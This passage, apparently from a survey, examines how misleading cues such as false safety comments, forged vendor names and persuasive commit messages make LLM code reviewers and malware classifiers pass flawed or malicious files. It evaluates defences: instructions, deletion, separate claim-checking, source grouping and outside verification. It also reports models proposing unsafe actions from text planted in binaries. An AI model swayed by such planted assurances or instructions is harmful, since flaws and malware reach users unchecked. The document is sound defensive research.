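| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% | 0.13 |

The detailed instruction removed most of the effect on Gemini and GPT but left more than half of it on the other six models. On Claude, both instructions increased the effect. The combined cues had misled Claude less often than the most effective single cue did (16% against 33%), so it may have treated so many reassurances as a warning sign. An instruction to disregard the context could have made it disregard that sign too.

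Even the good results are hard to interpret, because the researchers tested the instructions only on flawed functions and always with the false metadata. The new instruction may have made Gemini ignore the metadata, or it may have made Gemini flag more functions, flawed or not. Some verdicts would also change on any rerun, so part of the remaining 6% may be due to chance.

Liu and Gao tried four ways of presenting their analyser's notes to DeepSeek Chat. The most successful was to reword each assurance as a claim for the model to verify. Among 83 flawed functions with false assurances, the share that the model found rose from 64% to 82%. But on 66 functions that they had not used before, it rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance (p = 0.30). The first increase was probably too high because they picked the best of the four methods on the same functions they used to measure it. The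 second test was small, so a modest real benefit is still possible.

The same problem occurs in malware analysis. When Choi and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to verify identity claims, it still judged 15 of 35 malicious files (42.9%) benign.

Instructions have a limited effect, probably because the model bases its verdict on the whole prompt, including the cue, and an instruction is only one part of it.

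### Removing the cue before the review

If a program deletes the cue before the model sees the file, the versions with and without the cue become identical. Any difference in the model's judgments is then random, so the residual share for that cue is zero. Of the measures covered here, only deletion guarantees this, and only for the text it removes.

Alexopoulos and colleagues measured the benefit of removing persuasive text on two widely used review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. They started with 32 code changes that reintroduced known flaws and that the tools had approved when accompanied by such text. Deleting the description restored detection in 16 cases. It worked better for Claude Code (12 of 17) than for CodeRabbit (4 of 15), which seems to have relied more on commit messages and comments. Deleting those as well restored detection in 12 of the remaining 16 cases. The last four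 changes passed even when they had never included persuasive text, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit.

Deletion worked better than any instruction, but the study did not test it on honest changes, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer needs the deleted text. A description may explain the purpose of a change or an assumption that is not visible in the diff.

Comments show the difficulty. Suppose this line stands above `set_name`:

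```c
/* Every caller checks that len is less than 32. */
```

A reviewer who sees only `set_name` can't tell whether the comment is true, so deleting the comment risks a false alarm and keeping it risks a missed flaw. An agent that can open the calling code loses less from the deletion, because it can look for the checks itself.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected removing all comments because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities. They tested two narrower measures against false safety comments. In one, a separate model deletes only the comments that cannot be verified from the visible code, which would include the one above. In the other, the detector first analyses a copy of the code without comments in a separate call, then sees the full version along with that analysis. Both measures protected detectors substantially better than instructions did, including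 an instruction to judge the code before considering the comments. The separate call probably helps because the comments cannot influence the first analysis.

Deleting assurances can also fail to undo the damage. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from their notes, DeepSeek Chat did no better on the functions that had carried false ones. Each false assurance had replaced a true warning, and deleting it did not restore the warning. On flawed functions with true notes, removing the assurances lowered recall by 10 points (p = 0.021), so the assurances had been helping the model there.

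The equivalent measure for names inside the code is to rename identifiers. A tool can replace `is_admin` with `v1` throughout without changing what the code does. A reviewer could still see that storing a long name overwrites the next field, but would no longer know that the field controls administrator rights. In the earlier experiments, renaming led some models to raise more false alarms, and long random identifiers also acted as a cue. Some names, such as `memcpy`, have to stay because the program needs those exact names to work.

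Author data is the easiest information to withhold. Shahriar and colleagues point out that an author's identity and a branch's name reveal little about a change, whereas descriptions and commit messages are often useful. In their tests, however, the useful text also contained the stronger cues, so removing only author identities and branch names removes the weakest influence. They suggest, but have not tested, withholding descriptions and commit messages while the model judges security, then using them separately to check whether the code does what its author says it does.

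VirusTotal and Microsoft withhold a binary's metadata, but this leaves any vendor name that appears in the file's other text. Deleting every readable string would remove those names, but the analyst would also lose much of the evidence.

### Checking each claim in a separate call

A reviewer can check whether a claim is true instead of deleting it. Liu and Gao's method uses two calls to the model. The first receives the function and a numbered list of the claims in the notes. For each claim, the model must quote the line that decides it and answer "confirmed", "refuted" or "unclear". The second call performs the review. Its prompt includes the confirmed claims, marks the unclear ones, and lists the refuted ones separately as contradicted by the code.

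The model's only task in the first call is to look for the line that the note describes, whereas in an ordinary review it can accept a false note without looking for that line.

After their best instruction failed, Liu and Gao compared new methods on one set of functions, chose this one and fixed their hypotheses before running it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, the method raised the share of flawed functions that DeepSeek Chat found from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002). The model found 23 functions that it had missed with the ordinary presentation, but missed six that it had found. With true notes, its accuracy stayed the same. Qwen Plus improved from 78% to 84% with false assurances, but the gain was not significant (p = 0.13). With true notes, the share of flawed functions it found fell by 5 points, which may also be chance.

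DeepSeek Chat gained more from checking than it had lost to the false assurances. With true notes and no checking, it found about 60% of the same flawed functions, so the false assurances had lowered detection by only about 6 points. The extra gain probably arises because a refuted assurance is a clue to the flaw. If the first call reports that a supposed length check does not exist, it has practically found the flaw. An earlier comparison supports this explanation, since listing the refuted claims raised detection by 13 points, while silently dropping them raised it by 6. A real analyser's mistakes won't always concern the operation that contains the flaw, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

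In another version, Liu and Gao tried to make the notes easier to check by printing the relevant source line beside each one. Detection did not improve, even though each false note now appeared next to the code that contradicted it. Having the model review the function before it saw any notes, then reconsider, helped it use true notes but gave little protection against false ones.

The method doubles the number of calls, though the first is short. Errors also remain because the same model does the checking. In a separate test, DeepSeek Chat confirmed 10% of the false assurances and called 14% unclear. It refuted every false assurance in only 36 of 57 flawed functions. A false claim that passes the check is arguably more dangerous than before, because the second call presents it as checked.

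The method has a bigger limitation with vendor names, because it only works on claims that can be checked by reading the code, and nobody can tell from the code of `set_name` whether Microsoft wrote it.

### Counting one source once

Suppose the words "Microsoft Corporation" appear once in a binary. One tool lists them among the file's strings, a decompiler shows them as a constant, and a third tool copies them into a summary. The model now has three reports but only one piece of evidence that Microsoft made the file, because all three repeat text that whoever built the file typed once. The second and third reports add nothing to the first, since they would appear whether or not Microsoft made the file.

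Counting one string as three independent pieces of evidence can inflate the estimated probability that a program has some ability. Suppose, using invented figures, that the string is three times as common in programs with the ability as in programs without it, and that the starting odds that a program has the ability are 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, the string raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Counting it three times multiplies the starting odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 and gives 75%.

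Santos-Grueiro built a benchmark, RARE-Bench, that includes this error, and tested a rule to prevent it. Each piece of tool output gets an identifier, and an external table that the model can't edit records where in the file the piece came from. The model drafts a report and cites identifiers for each claim. A fixed program then determines whether the claim has enough support of the right type. With grouping, the program counts cited pieces from the same origin as one instead of counting each separately.

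In tests on 20 new programs with two models, the checking program accepted 23 of 40 false claims without grouping. With grouping, it accepted none and kept all 40 properly supported claims. Both versions judged the same drafts, so differences in the models' answers can't explain the result. When Santos-Grueiro replaced the table of origins with one that gave every piece its own origin, the two versions made the same decisions in all 384 comparisons. This shows that the advantage of grouping came from the record of origins.

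A second test used the real analysis tools Ghidra, r2pipe and angr on 16 more programs. The program accepted all 32 false claims without grouping, but with grouping it accepted none and again kept all 32 supported claims. For half of the false claims, the three outputs came from different places in the file but could be traced back to one source. The program accepted all 16 of these when it grouped by place alone, so it also needed a record of how each piece derived from others, and it can't group pieces whose connection wasn't recorded.

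Using a single tool would have avoided the false agreement, because no draft based on one tool had enough support for a false claim. But with some tools it would also have lost good evidence. The program accepted all 16 supported claims with Ghidra alone, nine with r2pipe alone, and five with angr alone.

The models themselves were still misled. In all 32 false cases of the second test, the free-text part of the draft repeated the claim that the program had rejected. Santos-Grueiro solved this by generating the final report only from the structured decisions. Grouping also had no effect on errors that did not involve repetition. The same false claim still passed in 10 of 64 drafts on versions of the programs without the misleading material.

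The false claims in the second test credited harmless programs with abilities they lacked, so the results don't directly measure protection against a reassuring name. The table would also need a broader rule for grouping a vendor's name, one that treats everything the file's maker typed as one source. The company field, the product field and a copyright line are in separate places, but the same person can write all three.

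### Settling facts outside the model

An ordinary program can check whether a file has a valid signature from Microsoft by verifying the signature and reading the name in the certificate. Choi and colleagues propose doing this before the language model sees the file, then marking each identity claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. A file with Microsoft's name in the company field and another company's certificate would be marked as contradicted. The researchers did not build or test the full system.

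The check is easy to run but often inconclusive. Shahriar and colleagues cite research finding that 95.4% of users do not sign their commits, so most claims about who wrote the code would come back "unverified", whether the person is honest or not. Even a verified signature does not show that code is safe, since the malicious code in the SolarWinds attack carried the company's real signature.

A verified field could also improve systems that score a model's claims by a fixed formula. In Choi's design, a claim that a file comes from a known publisher can lower its suspicion score enough to prevent an alert. If the formula counted only verified publishers, an unverified name would no longer lower the score directly. The name could still affect the score indirectly, because the model reads it while deciding which suspicious behaviours to report and how severe they are. The formula uses those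 claims, and Choi acknowledges that the scoring does not establish whether they are correct.

For a vulnerability, the best outside check is often to run the code. This test gives `set_name` a name of 33 letters:

```c
void test_long_name(void)
{
    struct user u = { .is_admin = 0 };
    char input[33];
    memset(input, 'A', sizeof input);
    set_name(&u, input, sizeof input);
    assert(u.is_admin == 0);
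}
```

The 33rd letter is written into `is_admin`, so the last line normally fails and reveals the flaw. After the repair, the test passes. A copyright line or a "reviewed: safe" comment can't affect the result, because neither is in the compiled program.

A passing test proves much less. With 32 letters instead of 33, only the zero that ends the text would land in `is_admin`. The flag was already zero, so the test would pass even though the function wrote past the end of the name. A tool that checks every memory access could catch that case, but only if some test uses a name that is too long. Someone also has to build the program and write the tests, which is much harder for a large project than for one function.

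The check has to examine behaviour rather than text. A search for the name of a safety function can match a comment that mentions it, and Alexopoulos and colleagues saw CodeRabbit approve a flawed change after such a match.

Running a suspicious file in isolation gives similar evidence about malware. Santos-Grueiro's rules require such evidence for some claims. Under these rules, a string can show only that the text is present, a claim about an ability may need code the program can reach, and a claim that the program did something needs a trusted record of it running. Even a trusted record may contain words the file's maker chose. If a monitoring tool records a network message, the record is good evidence that the program sent it, but not that the message is true.

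### Why some effect should remain

There is a general argument for expecting these measures to leave something behind. It has four premises:

1. A useful reviewer has to read some text that does not affect what the program does.
2. For some programs, the evidence in the code leaves the reviewer close to its threshold between "safe" and "flawed".
3. If a cue in that text shifts the reviewer's estimate even slightly, it will change some of those close verdicts.
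4. No available measure reduces the shift to zero for every cue in the text that the reviewer keeps.

It follows that some verdicts will continue to depend on surface cues.

Most real reviews require information from outside the code. In many of the samples in AWS's Deception Benchmark, for example, the verdict depended on a network rule that was not in the code. But a small function may contain everything needed to judge it. In that case, a company could delete all the comments and metadata, which would completely remove their effect on the model's verdict.

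The second premise is about current models and will probably matter less as they improve. A model that could fully analyze a program would have little uncertainty about its flaws. Uncertainty about whether a program is malware may last longer, because the code doesn't always show who is supposed to use it.

The third premise is mostly arithmetic. If a cue shifts the reviewer's estimate by a small amount w, then

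share of verdicts changed ≈ w × density of cases at the threshold

where the density measures how closely cases crowd around the threshold. A measure that removes nine tenths of w will remove about nine tenths of the changed verdicts. The share reaches zero only if w is zero or there are no cases near the threshold. At a large service, even a tiny share matters. If a leftover cue changed one verdict in a thousand, a service that judged two million files a day would get 2,000 different verdicts.

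The fourth premise is the weakest, since it generalises from a few experiments, most of them on models that are no longer the newest. Every model tested still showed some effect when given instructions, and separate checking missed some false claims. Someone may yet find a better method. The argument also doesn't establish how large the remaining effect must be, and it could be too small to measure for a strong model with well-chosen inputs.

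One can accept all four premises and still object that the remaining influence need not matter, because a misled model does no harm if something else catches its mistake. Santos-Grueiro's work includes an example, although it concerns planted instructions rather than cues. After the system marked all text from the binary as data, the models still proposed an unsafe action from that text in 15 of 40 cases. A fixed rule outside the model blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst.

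For a missed flaw, the expected harm is

r × q × M

where r is the probability that the cue makes the model pass the flaw, q is the probability that the later checks miss it too, and M is the damage. With r at 5% and q at 10%, only one flaw in 200 would escape because of the cue. That may be acceptable, and a company might reduce q more easily than r.

The objection is sound if the later checks happen regardless of the model's verdict. Often they don't, because the model is meant to save that work. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), which describes a system for sorting possible malware, points out that a file wrongly cleared as harmless leaves the queue, so the mistake is hard to correct. A harmless file passed on for further analysis wastes some effort, but an analyst can still clear it. The system therefore has a third option besides "benign" and "malicious", for files it can't resolve. It flagged or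 passed on 77% of the malware and cleared 94% of the harmless files. An outside check that covered only the files it flagged or passed on would miss the other 23% of the malware.

A company can reduce this risk by letting reassuring text change the order of the work but not cancel a check, though it would lose some of the savings. For the files that matter most here, q is also likely to be higher, because cues mainly change verdicts on code that is hard to judge, and such code is often hard to test. If q were 50% for those flaws instead of 10%, one in 40 would escape rather than one in 200. Outside checks can make the remaining effect harmless where they settle the question completely, as with a forged signature, but the model's verdict isn't needed in those cases.
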